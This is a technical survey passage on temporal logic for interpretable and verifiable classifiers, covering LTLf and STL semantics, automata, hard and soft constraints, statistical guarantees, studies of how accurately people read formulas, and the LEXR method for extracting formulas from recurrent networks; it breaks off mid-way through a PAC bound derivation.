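# Temporal Logic and Logical Constraints for Interpretable and Provably Guaranteed Classifiers

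## Classifiers, anomaly detectors and the logic used to state rules about them

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time, such as "every alarm is eventually acknowledged". Computer scientists first used it to specify how concurrent programs should behave. Machine-learning researchers now also use it to describe in readable form which inputs a neural network accepts, and to constrain a network's outputs to satisfy rules already known to hold in the domain. They hope to obtain a decision rule that a person can read or a claim about the network's behaviour that someone can prove, neither of which a neural network provides on its own.

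### What the networks compute

A sequence classifier is a function that maps a sequence of observations, such as sensor readings, video frames or event log entries, to one of a fixed set of labels. A classifier with two labels accepts or rejects each sequence. The usual example is a recurrent neural network, which reads the sequence one step at a time and updates a vector of numbers at each step. A final layer turns the last vector into a label. Someone who wants to know why the network rejected a particular sequence has only these vectors and a large number of weights to examine. Training pushes the network towards the right labels for sequences in the training set, but does not guarantee which label it will give to any other sequence.

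An anomaly detector has less information to learn from than a classifier because labelled anomalies are scarce and seldom cover all the ways things can go wrong. The usual approach is therefore to learn a model of normal data and treat large deviations from it as anomalies (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020, *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*). If p⁺ is the probability density of normal behaviour, an anomaly is an input x with p⁺(x) ≤ τ, for some small τ. In most applications p⁺ is unknown, so the detector uses data to compute an anomaly score that is high where the normal density is low. It flags an input when the score passes a threshold.

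In a deep detector, a neural network computes the anomaly score. A common design is the autoencoder, which compresses an input to a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. An autoencoder trained only on normal data tends to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so the size of the error serves as the score. Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, applied this method to simulated aircraft engines with 21 sensors each. They trained a recurrent autoencoder on the first 85% of every engine's recorded life, which they assumed was healthy, and looked for rising errors in the last 10%.

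The threshold is a separate choice that trades false alarms against missed anomalies. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) describes a detector whose threshold keeps the false-positive rate, the share of normal inputs it flags, below 0.001. A detector that scored one normal input per second at that rate could still raise about 86 false alarms a day. In the experiments of *From Patterns to Threats* (2026), on computer-controlled machinery, very cautious thresholds meant that nearly every alarm was genuine, but the detector missed more anomalies.

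None of this yields an explanation. *A New Framework for Explainable Rare Cell Identification in Single-Cell Transcriptomics Data* (2026) notes that, for autoencoders in biology, the score is a single number produced by opaque layers and doesn't identify any property of the input that anyone could check. The score can also reflect rarity, while operators usually care about rule breaches. *Neuro-Symbolic Process Anomaly Detection* (Gaikwad, van der Aalst and Park, 2026) found that detectors for business-process logs give high errors to rare sequences that follow all the rules, just as they do to faulty ones.

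A good test result also does not guarantee correct results on new inputs. Normal behaviour can drift after engineers set the threshold, and the "normal" training data may contain undetected anomalies. Ruff and colleagues list both as standing difficulties. In *Provable Guarantees for Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection through Logical Constraints*, Katzke, Lutz and colleagues (2024) add that noise or a small deliberate change to an input can considerably alter a deep network's output.

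### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

Rules about sequences are stated in terms of propositions and traces. A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about one time step, such as "the alarm is on". A trace is a finite, non-empty sequence of time steps, each listing the propositions that are true at that step. The mapping from raw data to propositions is called the grounding. For an event log the grounding is trivial, because the entries already name the activities. For video a neural network has to supply it, and the network can be wrong. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a production line with the rule "do not package until inspection has been completed". If the perception network misreads some of the images, a sequence that breaks the rule is judged compliant. Anything established by logic is therefore true of the propositions, but may not hold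 for the raw data if the grounding is wrong.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to ordinary propositional logic. Its original version concerns infinite sequences. Most classifiers read finite ones, and for these the usual choice is LTLf, which has the same syntax but a meaning over finite traces; the standard reference is De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Formulas follow the grammar

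φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

where p is a proposition, and "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are abbreviations in the usual way. Number the steps of a trace from 0 to *last*. The temporal operators then have these meanings at a step i:

- X φ ("next") is true if i is not the last step and φ is true at step i+1.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true at some step j from i to *last*, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.
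- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true at some step from i to *last*. It abbreviates *true* U φ.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true at every step from i to *last*. It abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0.

The order of until's two arguments is easy to confuse. De Giacomo and Vardi's informal gloss reverses them, although their formal clause is right. The packaging rule becomes (¬package) U inspect. This also requires an inspection to take place, so a trace with no packaging and no inspection violates it. If such a trace should be allowed, the rule needs the weaker form ((¬package) U inspect) ∨ G ¬package.

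Formulas can also behave unexpectedly at the end of a finite trace. X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, because no next step exists, so ¬X φ and X ¬φ are not equivalent. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot with the rule G(low → X charge), which requires it to charge immediately after any step with a low battery. A trace that ends on a low battery always breaks this rule. The weak next operator is true at the last step by definition, so replacing X with it would allow a low battery there. G F φ means that φ keeps recurring forever over infinite sequences, but over finite traces, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both G F φ and F G φ mean only that φ is true at the last step.

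The formula G(a → F b) behaves better. It means that whenever a occurs, b occurs then or later. This rule is called "response" and is among the most common in practice. The table shows the formula's value on two traces that differ only at their final step, where a is "the alarm is on" and b is "the operator acknowledges".

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trace, true propositions | a | none | b | a | b |
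| F b | true | true | true | true | true |
| a → F b | true | true | true | true | true |
| G(a → F b) | true | true | true | true | true |
| Second trace, true propositions | a | none | b | a | none |
| F b | true | true | true | false | false |
| a → F b | true | true | true | false | true |
| G(a → F b) | false | false | false | false | true |

The formula is easiest to evaluate from right to left, because F b is true at a step exactly when b is true there or F b is true at the next step. In the first trace, b is true at step 4, so F b is true at every step. Every alarm therefore has an acknowledgement at or after it, and the formula is true at step 0. In the second trace, b is false at steps 3 and 4, so F b is false at both. The implication is still true at step 4, because there is no alarm there, but it is false at step 3, where the second alarm occurs. G requires the implication to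 hold at every step, so the formula is false at step 0 even though the first alarm was acknowledged.

When a rule contains an "eventually", a verdict on an unfinished sequence is provisional. A monitor that had read the first trace only as far as step 3 would have returned "violated", and step 4 would have reversed that verdict. The formula also accepts an acknowledgement in the same step as the alarm, whereas Gaikwad and colleagues translate the response rule into a first-order formula in which b must come strictly later. The two readings agree on their event logs, where each step holds a single activity, but can differ when several propositions are true in the same step.

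### From formulas to automata

Fionda and colleagues explain that an LTLf formula is itself a classifier of traces. It puts a trace in class 1 if the trace satisfies it and in class 0 otherwise. To run this classifier step by step, one can translate the formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA has a finite set of states, including an initial state and some accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each current state and input. It accepts a trace if the DFA is in an accepting state after reading it.

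Two states are enough for G(a → F b). The machine starts in "nothing pending", which is accepting, and moves to "pending" when it reads a step with a and without b. It returns when it reads a step with b, and otherwise stays put. On the first trace of the table, it passes through "pending", "pending", "nothing pending", "pending", "nothing pending", and accepts. On the second, it ends in "pending" and rejects.

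Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, which accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. The standard construction has three steps. The first converts the formula to an alternating automaton, which takes only linear time according to *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024). The second produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same input and can be exponentially larger than the formula. The third makes this automaton deterministic by using each new state to represent a set of old ones. This can add a second exponential increase in size, as De Giacomo and Vardi explain in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*. In the worst case, the size of the DFA is therefore doubly exponential in the formula's length n, on the order of 2^(2^n), which already exceeds four billion at n = 5.

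Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) note in *DeepDFA* that, despite the worst-case bound on its size, the automaton is often quite small in practice, and that scalable tools exist for computing it. The bound still matters when many rules are joined by "and", because the states of the combined automaton have to record the progress of every rule at once.

The translation does not always work in the other direction. LTLf can express exactly the properties that first-order logic can express over finite traces. These are also the properties that star-free regular expressions can describe, and they are a proper subset of those that automata can recognise. De Giacomo and Vardi's simplest example of a property that LTLf cannot express is "the trace has even length". A DFA can recognise it with two states, switching between them at every step. So if a network has learned to count modulo two, an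 automaton may describe its behaviour exactly, while an LTLf formula can at best approximate it. De Giacomo and Vardi therefore introduced a richer logic, LDLf, which puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators and can express every property that automata can recognise.

### Rules about numbers

Sensor data consist of real numbers, which one may not want to reduce to propositions by hand. Signal temporal logic (STL), which *Guided by Stars* (2025) traces to a 2004 paper by Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković, allows formulas to compare signals with numbers and puts time bounds on the operators. F_[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some moment between a and b time units from now, and G_[a,b] φ means that it holds throughout that interval. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, also by Maler and Ničković, gives the example of a circuit whose signal x must always stay between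 −6 and 6. Within 600 time units of each trigger, x must also fall below 1 in absolute value and stay there for at least 300. In STL this reads G(|x| < 6 ∧ (↑trigger → F_[0,600] G_[0,300] |x| < 1)), where the arrow marks the moment at which the trigger rises. Besides a true-or-false verdict, an STL formula gives each signal a robustness value, which measures how strongly the signal satisfies or violates the formula.

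Many useful rules concern only a network's numerical inputs and outputs, without reference to time. They are often written in quantifier-free linear arithmetic, which compares weighted sums of variables with constants and combines these comparisons using "and", "or" and "not", but has no "for all" or "there exists". Katzke and colleagues proposed such a rule for a detector of surprising answers in a survey about benefits for job-seekers. It requires the detector to output a high expected acceptance rate whenever the system recommends a benefit for a strong candidate. With three skill scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, a recommendation r that is 0 or 1, and an expected acceptance rate y, one could write (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≥ 2.4 ∧ r = 1) → y ≥ 0.9, where the cut-offs are only illustrative. This rule relates an output to the inputs, but others restrict only the outputs. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*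 (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) gives the example "whatever the network labels a shark it must also label a fish".

A formula is in disjunctive normal form (DNF) when it is a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a list of conditions joined by "and". Suppose a model predicts the state p of a pump and the flow f behind it. The rule (p = 0 ∧ f = 0) ∨ (p = 1 ∧ f ≥ 2 ∧ f ≤ 5) is in DNF and allows two cases, either pump off with no flow or pump on with a flow between 2 and 5. DNF suits neural networks because satisfying any one alternative satisfies the whole rule, and in *MultiplexNet*, Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues built a network that learns which alternative to choose. Any quantifier-free formula can be rewritten in DNF, but the result can be much longer, since joining n two-way choices with "and" produces 2ⁿ alternatives.

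### Constraints and promises

There are two basic ways to impose such a rule on a network. A soft constraint penalises violations during training but does not rule them out afterwards. Gaikwad and colleagues use their response rules in this way. Their training objective is a weighted sum of the reconstruction error and a term for the degree, between 0 and 1, to which the autoencoder's output satisfies the rule. Training can therefore accept a larger reconstruction error in exchange for better rule satisfaction, or the reverse, and either may be worse on a new input. A hard constraint uses the network's structure to make violations impossible. For sharks and fish, one could add a last layer that replaces the fish score with the larger of the fish and shark scores. If both labels have the same cut-off, the network then cannot label an input a shark without also labelling it a fish, whatever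 the input or the weights.

A hard constraint is therefore guaranteed by construction to hold for all inputs, including ones unlike anything in the training data, and it still holds after retraining. Hoernle and colleagues claim 100% satisfaction for their rules in this sense. The guarantee covers only the rule, so a network can always respect the hierarchy of fish and still label a trout as a shark.

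Verification tools can also prove properties of a trained network without changing it. Given a property, for example that no change below a certain size to a given input alters the label, they try to prove or refute it mathematically. A proof is as strong as one based on the architecture, but it applies only to the current weights, so any retraining invalidates it. Katzke and colleagues also point out that a refutation does not help to repair the network. They contrast both verification and architectural guarantees with training for robustness through extra data or penalty terms, which may work well but supports only empirical claims.

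A statistical guarantee is weaker and often much easier to obtain. It allows errors but limits their frequency on a stated distribution of inputs. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the error on that distribution is below ε with probability at least 1−δ. Suppose someone fixes a formula in advance and then finds that a network agrees with it on 300 independent random traces from one source. If the two disagreed on 1% or more of traces from that source, the probability of 300 agreements would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. We can therefore be at least 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of traces from that source.

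Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee for single predictions by returning a set of labels. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to classifiers that consist of an STL formula. The method scores how badly each labelled example in a held-out calibration set fits the classifier, and uses a high quantile of these scores as a cut-off. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the method returns every label whose score is within the cut-off. This set contains the true label with probability at least 90%, provided that the calibration data and the new input come from the same distribution and are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The set may contain both labels, which satisfies the guarantee but doesn't help classify the input.

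The condition about the distribution is a particular problem for anomaly detectors. Calibration on normal data can limit the rate of false alarms on further normal data from the same source, but not the share of anomalies that the detector misses, because anomalies come from a different distribution that nobody has sampled. Much of the appeal of hard constraints for anomaly detection is that they hold wherever the next input comes from.

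## Writing the rule, and checking that people read it correctly

All these guarantees apply to the formula as written. If the formula differs from what its author meant, a hard constraint enforces the wrong rule on every input, and a proof shows only that the network satisfies that rule.

### From a requirement to a formula

A chemical plant might require that "when the pressure gets too high, the relief valve must open promptly". Whoever writes the formula has to decide which propositions it will mention. "High" could mean a reading above 8 bar, and "open" could mean that the valve is at least 90% open. A subtler choice is whether "open" describes a state or a change. A valve that was already open when the pressure rose is in the right state, but it did not open. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022), a study of how people read and write LTL, encountered this ambiguity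 with the phrase "Blue will turn on". The researchers meant that a blue light is on now or later, but some students reasonably specified a change from off to on. In LTLf, the state is *open*, and the change is ¬open ∧ X open.

The form of the data largely determines which logic to use. For a log of events, LTLf is suitable, and the requirement becomes G(high → F open). This loses the word "promptly", because F allows any delay up to the end of the trace. For continuous sensor signals, STL can keep it: G(pressure > 8 → F_[0,5] valve ≥ 0.9) requires the valve position to be at least 0.9 at some point within five seconds. If each row of a table has one pressure and one valve position, and the order of rows doesn't matter, linear arithmetic is enough: pressure > 8 → valve ≥ 0.9.

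Authors who choose LTLf can often start from a template. DECLARE, a modelling language from process mining (the analysis of event logs), consists of such templates, and Andreoni and colleagues list eight of them. The table gives four common ones, each with a plausible misreading and a short trace on which the misreading gives the wrong verdict.

| Template | Formula | Misreading | Trace | Formula's verdict |
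|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | G(a → F b) | every a needs its own b | a, a, b | accepts |
| Precedence | ((¬b) U a) ∨ G ¬b | every b needs its own a | a, b, b | accepts |
| Chain succession | G(a ↔ X b) | b must directly follow every a, but may also occur without one | none, b | rejects |
| Not co-existence | F a → ¬F b | a and b may not be true at the same step | a, b | rejects |

Under the response rule, one acknowledgement clears any number of earlier alarms. Under the precedence rule, a single inspection at the start of the day permits packaging for the rest of the trace. Someone who wants a fresh inspection before every package has to impose the precedence rule again after each package. If P is the precedence formula, b is packaging, and X_w is the weak next operator, the stricter rule is P ∧ G(b → X_w P).

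The name "chain succession" can mislead, because Andreoni and colleagues use it for the one-way rule G(a → X b), which other work on DECLARE usually calls "chain response". The two-way rule in the table also requires an a directly before each b, but its formula still allows a trace to begin with b, because X b never refers to the first step. The "not co-existence" template rejects any trace that contains both a and b, however far apart they are. Its name could be misread as banning them only at the same moment, which would be G ¬(a ∧ b).

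### Mistakes that a solver can find

A satisfiability solver determines whether any trace satisfies a formula and, if so, produces one. For LTLf this problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be very hard in the worst case. Fionda and colleagues note that bounding the length of the trace makes the problem NP-complete, which is still hard but usually more manageable. Someone writing a rule can use a solver to look for three common kinds of mistake.

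A rule can be vacuously true. G(a → F b), for example, is true on every trace in which a never occurs. If the alarm never rang while a log was being recorded, the log satisfies the rule but provides no evidence about whether anyone acknowledges alarms. To check that a rule can also be satisfied when a occurs, the rule's author can use the solver to search for a trace that satisfies both the rule and F a. For the response rule, the solver will find one, such as a followed by b. If it finds none, only traces without an a can satisfy the rule.

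Greenman, Prasad and colleagues included a rule of that kind in a later survey that also covered LTLf, reported in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. They asked people to describe G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)). Every red step requires another two steps later, so no finite trace with a red step can satisfy the formula. Seven answers missed this, including one from a symposium of specialists in finite-trace logics. One of the seven respondents wrote only that the trace needed at least three steps. The solver's test establishes only that a trace with an *a* can satisfy the rule, so someone still has to count how many traces in the data contain an *a*.

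The red-light rule fails because strong next requires a step that a finite trace may not have. Using weak next instead can make a formula accept traces it should reject. The same survey asked for a formula in which blue is on at the first step, off at the second, and alternates from then on. Nine student answers were blue ∧ G(blue → X_w(¬blue ∧ X_w blue)). This formula accepts a trace with a single blue step, although the prompt requires at least two steps. An author who is unsure which operator to use can use the solver to find a trace that satisfies the weak version of a rule and violates the strong one. For the delivery robot's charging rule, the solver could return a single step with a low battery. The author then only has to decide whether that trace should pass.

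Rules can also contradict themselves or one another. Two people in the survey wrote G(blue ∧ X ¬blue) for the alternating light, which requires blue to be on at every step and off at the next. A solver would report that no trace satisfies it. Conflicts between separate rules are harder to spot. Suppose an insurer has the rules G(claim → F pay) and F fraud → ¬F pay, where *fraud* means that someone has flagged the case. The solver finds a trace that satisfies both, such as a claim followed by a payment, and each rule passes the test for vacuity. But if the author adds both F claim and F fraud, no trace remains. Every flagged case with a claim breaks one of the rules whatever the staff do, so a detector that enforced both would raise an alarm on every such case. The triggers of different rules are therefore worth testing together. When there are many rules, some solvers can also return a minimal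 unsatisfiable core, a set of formulas that cannot all be true together but become satisfiable if any one is removed.

A solver cannot check a formula against what its author meant. Greenman and colleagues (2022) point out that a formula can pass vacuity and similar checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic.

### How well people read and write formulas

Researchers who learn temporal formulas from data often justify the choice by saying people can read the result. Raha et al. (2022), for example, call LTL formulas "typically easy to interpret by human users". Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence in papers published between 2012 and 2022. They found 25 that claimed temporal logic is interpretable. Three of these cited supporting work from the social sciences, and none tested whether anyone other than the authors could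 interpret a formula.

The two surveys led by Greenman provide some of the missing evidence. In the 2022 study, 90 students wrote and answered questions, and the researchers selected the questions that exposed the most misunderstandings. They then put these to another 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The later survey covered students at two universities and the symposium's attendees. The formulas were short and described simple things such as three coloured lights. The table gives the share of wrong answers when people translated formulas into English and when they wrote formulas themselves.

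| Survey | Group | Reading, % wrong | Writing, % wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Little Tricky Logic* | 57 students | 23 | 47 |
| | 29 researchers | 15 | 28 |
| | 11 students, thinking aloud | 24 | 47 |
| *Misconceptions* | 22 students, UK, 2023 | 16 | 21 |
| | 18 students, UK, 2024 | 16 | 25 |
| | 24 symposium respondents | 20 | 34 |
| | 31 students, US, before any lecture on LTL | 48 | 66 |
| | 24 students, US, after a lecture | 39 | 63 |

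These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the groups answered different sets of questions and the symposium's attendees were short of time. Still, people in all eight groups made more mistakes in writing than in reading. The most common mistake when writing LTL in the 2022 study was leaving out an "always". When reading, half of the 57 students overlooked that p U q requires q to become true at some point. Others assumed that p must become false as soon as q is true.

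Experts made some of the same errors. When asked to state that a red light is on exactly once, 14 people in the later survey, some of them from the symposium, wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red). This formula requires only that there is a last time the light is on, so it allows any number of earlier times. The 2022 study also wrongly calls the formula (G red) U (¬red) unsatisfiable. Any trace that begins with the light off satisfies it, because "until" can be fulfilled at the first step.

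Translating a formula into English is easier than deciding whether it is safe to rely on. Siu and colleagues tested the harder task by showing 62 people a grid on which a blue team plays capture the flag, together with an STL formula that constrains the team's movements. Participants had to say whether the formula was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win the game, whether it allowed plans that lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 formulas were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

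People tended to approve formulas, so they did well on valid ones. They usually failed to notice when a formula allowed the blue team to lose, which is the more dangerous error. Translating the symbols into English or drawing the formula as a decision tree made no significant difference. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

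Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people judge formulas more accurately if they have to work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten formulas "valid" or "invalid" in a similar game. Two groups had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the formula before answering "valid", or one losing path that satisfied it before answering "invalid". One of these groups also received automatic feedback on whether its paths satisfied the formula. Accuracy was 67% with feedback, 66% without, and 62% in a control group that drew no paths. The differences were not significant. The groups that drew paths took about twice as long. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths violated the formula they were supposed to satisfy.

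All three groups did better than chance. The second experiment offered fewer answers to choose from, so the rise from 45% to 65% between the two experiments does not show that people had improved. Both experiments used an artificial game, and many of the participants were novices who had a single session to learn the notation. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an engineer with years of experience would handle rules about a familiar machine. But they undermine the idea that a formula is readable simply because its symbols have exact meanings.

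### Formula size as a measure of interpretability

Without human studies, researchers often use size as a proxy for interpretability. They count the symbols in a formula, its levels of nesting or the states of an automaton, and treat the smaller object as easier to understand. This is part of the appeal of using a solver to extract minimal formulas from neural networks, which a later section covers.

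Both game experiments measured formula size, and it did not significantly predict correct answers in either. The formulas had 17 to 49 symbols in the first experiment and 43 to 97 in the second. This is only weak evidence that size doesn't matter. Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors on larger formulas and suspect that other factors masked the effect, and a formula with a thousand symbols is very likely harder to read than one with ten. But within the range of sizes that researchers usually call interpretable, having fewer symbols has not been enough to make people accurate.

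Greenman's surveys support this, since people misread formulas with only one or two temporal operators. A preference for small formulas can even favour a wrong one. The mistaken formula for "exactly once", F(red ∧ X G ¬red), has seven symbols, while a correct version for infinite traces, (¬red) U (red ∧ X G ¬red), has nine. A learner that returns the smallest formula consistent with its examples would choose the mistaken one over the correct one unless the examples included a trace, labelled negative, in which red is on more than once but only finitely many times.

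Defenders of logical classifiers can reply that reading them isn't the main point. In *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*, Shvo, Li and colleagues (2020) learned automata as classifiers and called them interpretable because people can query them, verify their properties, edit them and translate them into other forms. They also argued that the best form of explanation depends on the user and the task, and left usability to a separate study. This is a good but partial reply. A solver can answer an exact question about a small automaton even if nobody can follow the diagram, and Siu and colleagues concede that experts rarely check formulas by hand.

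But someone has to phrase the question, and people make most mistakes when writing formulas. For example, Shvo and colleagues state that one of their automata satisfies "always eventually" for the location that an agent is trying to reach. By their English paraphrase, the automaton also accepts traces that continue with anything after the agent gets there. Over finite traces, "always eventually" would require the trace to end at that location, so they needed "eventually" instead.

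### Checking a rule with example traces

Training can address some of these misconceptions. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents an online tutor that adapts its questions to a learner's mistakes. People can also judge concrete traces, which they find easier than formulas. The UK students in the later survey got only 2 to 3% of such questions wrong. *STL Debugger* (*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, 2024) generates example signals for a formula, so that whoever wrote it can notice where it differs from what they meant and revise it. The paper reports that even its own authors, who have a background in logic, benefited from the tool.

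The examples are most useful when they separate one plausible formula from another. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a tool called PICK. A language model proposes several formulas for a requirement written in plain English. The tool takes two of them, computes traces that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks the user to classify those traces. It drops formulas that conflict with the user's answers and repeats the process.

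Suppose the candidate formulas for "red is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first" are red ∧ F G ¬red and (¬red) U (red ∧ X G ¬red). The trace "red, red, none" satisfies only the first formula, and the trace "none, red, none" satisfies only the second. A user can therefore choose the right formula by rejecting the first trace and accepting the second, without reading either formula.

In the experiments, PICK was significantly better than showing people the candidate formulas. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a talk about this work, reports a study with participants who knew essentially no LTL. The median participant had to classify 8 to 13 traces when there were three to nine candidates to choose from. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) likewise assumes a user who knows the intended behaviour but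 cannot write it in temporal logic. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) replaces the user with language models, which judge whether example traces match the plain-language requirement. It accepts a formula when the models' judgements call for few corrections and a separately generated candidate is close to it in meaning. This saves human effort, but two candidates can agree because both encode the same misreading of the requirement.

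The same problem limits any method that only compares candidates with one another. Over finite traces, both formulas for "exactly one state" wrongly reject the trace none, red. The formula red ∧ F G ¬red rejects it because red is off at the first step, and (¬red) U (red ∧ X G ¬red) rejects it because strong next is false at the last step. Because both make this error, a trace on which they disagree cannot reveal it. The correct formula, which uses weak next, is not among the candidates. PICK can report that no candidate fits once the user's answers have eliminated them all. It also alters formulas to mimic known misconceptions, which can add alternatives that the language model left out.

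## Explaining a trained recurrent network with a temporal formula

Formulas can come from trained networks as well as from people. A network that accepts some sequences and rejects others computes a rule. If a temporal formula describes that rule, a person can compare it with what the developers intended, or give it to a solver. *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (Ghosh and Neider, 2020) presents a tool for finding such formulas, called LEXR, short for "LTL explains RNNs". LEXR treats the network as a black box. It feeds in sequences, records which ones the network accepts, and searches for a formula that classifies them the same way. The formula describes the network's behaviour on many sequences, not the reasons for a single decision.

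### Queries, proposals and counterexamples

A formula for everything a network does may be too large to be of any use. The user of LEXR therefore asks about one region of inputs at a time, and states the region as an LTLf formula called the query. Write L(R) for the set of sequences that the network R accepts and L(ψ) for the set that satisfies the query ψ. LEXR looks for a formula φ with

L(φ) = L(R) ∩ L(ψ).

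φ should be true on exactly the sequences that satisfy the query and that the network accepts. Each step of a sequence carries a single symbol here, so exactly one proposition is true at each step. Suppose a network accepts only sequences made entirely of a's or entirely of b's. For the query F a, the right answer is then G a. The query "true" covers all inputs.

Exact equality is usually unachievable, because networks can compute rules that no LTLf formula expresses and nobody can test infinitely many sequences. LEXR therefore looks for an approximation. Given a probability distribution D over finite sequences, the error of φ is the probability that a sequence drawn from D belongs to one side of the equation but not the other. The user chooses ε and δ, and LEXR tries to find, with probability at least 1−δ, a formula whose error is below ε.

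A learner and a verifier take turns. The learner keeps a set of labelled examples and proposes the smallest formula consistent with all of them. The verifier draws a batch of random sequences from D, runs the network on each, and evaluates the query and the proposed formula. Any sequence on which the two sides of the equation differ is a counterexample. The verifier labels it positive if the network accepts it and it satisfies the query, and negative otherwise. The learner then adds it to its examples. The loop ends when a batch contains no counterexample or the user's time limit runs out.

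Suppose a network accepts exactly the sequences that contain an a, and the query is "true". The learner has the positive example "b, a" and the negative example "b, b". Both start with b, so no single proposition separates them, but F a and X a both do. If the learner proposes X a, the verifier will soon draw a sequence such as "b, b, a", which the network accepts and X a rejects. With that example added, F a is the only formula of size two that fits.

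### Finding the smallest formula with a solver

LEXR adapts its learner from an algorithm in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018). The original algorithm reduces the search for a formula to propositional satisfiability (SAT), the problem of assigning true or false to each variable in a formula without temporal operators so that the formula is true. For each size n, it builds a propositional formula Φₙ that is satisfiable exactly when some temporal formula with n distinct subformulas fits all the examples.

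Φₙ describes an unknown formula as n numbered nodes, one for each subformula, with node n standing for the whole. It uses these variables:

- x_{i,λ} is true if node i carries the symbol λ, which is a proposition or an operator.
- l_{i,j} and r_{i,j} are true if node j is the left or right argument of node i. Arguments always have smaller numbers than the node that uses them.
- y_{i,t}, with a separate copy for every trace, is true if the subformula at node i is true at step t of that trace.

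One set of constraints ensures that the x, l and r variables describe a well-formed formula, for example by giving each node exactly one symbol. A second set makes the y variables follow the meaning of the operators. For example, if node i is the negation of node j, then y_{i,t} must be the opposite of y_{j,t} at every step t. Finally, y_{n,0} must be true for every positive trace and false for every negative one.

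For the formula F a, node 1 is labeled a, node 2 is labeled F, and l_{2,1} is true. On "b, a", y_{1,1} is true, which makes y_{2,0} true as required. On "b, b", y_{1,t} is false at both steps, so y_{2,0} is false. The solver finds such values, and the x, l and r variables then give the formula.

Neider and Gavran start with n = 1 and increase n by one until Φₙ is satisfiable, so the first formula they find has minimal size. LEXR instead uses a binary search over the size, and changes the constraints for X so that it is false at the last step of a finite trace. Both searches must end, because some formula always separates two finite, disjoint sets of traces. One can build such a formula by describing a place where the traces differ for each pair of a positive and a negative trace, then joining these descriptions with "and" and "or". This formula merely memorises the examples. Searching for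 the smallest formula prevents this, which matters even if, as discussed in the previous section, small size does little to help people read formulas accurately.

Finding a minimal formula takes a lot of computation. The number of variables in Φₙ grows with n² and with n times the total length of the traces, and the length of Φₙ can grow with the cube of both n and the trace length. Neider and Gavran tested the method on 192 sets of examples. It frequently ran out of time when a set contained more than about 2,000 steps in total, which is equivalent to 200 traces of ten steps each. Their faster version runs the solver on small subsets of the examples and joins the resulting formulas in a decision tree. With its default settings, it finished all 192 sets in an average of 21 seconds each, but its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large.

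*Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2023) proves by a reduction from SAT that learning LTL formulas from examples is NP-hard in general. Unless P = NP, every algorithm that always finds a smallest formula therefore takes more than polynomial time on some inputs, whatever encoding it uses. The size requirement makes the problem hard, since the memorising formula is easy to write down.

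### The PAC guarantee

The verifier's batches grow from round to round. In round i it draws

rᵢ = ⌈(1/ε)(i ln 2 − ln δ)⌉

sequences. With ε = δ = 0.05, the values that Ghosh and Neider used, this comes to 74 sequences in round 1 and 199 in round 10. Lowering ε to 0.001 raises the first batch to 3,689.

To see why these numbers suffice, suppose that the formula proposed in round i is bad, meaning that its error is at least ε. A single random sequence then fails to reveal a disagreement with probability at most 1−ε. The sequences in the batch are independent, so the probability that all of them fail is at most

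(1−ε)^{rᵢ} ≤ e^{−εrᵢ} ≤ 2^{−i} δ.

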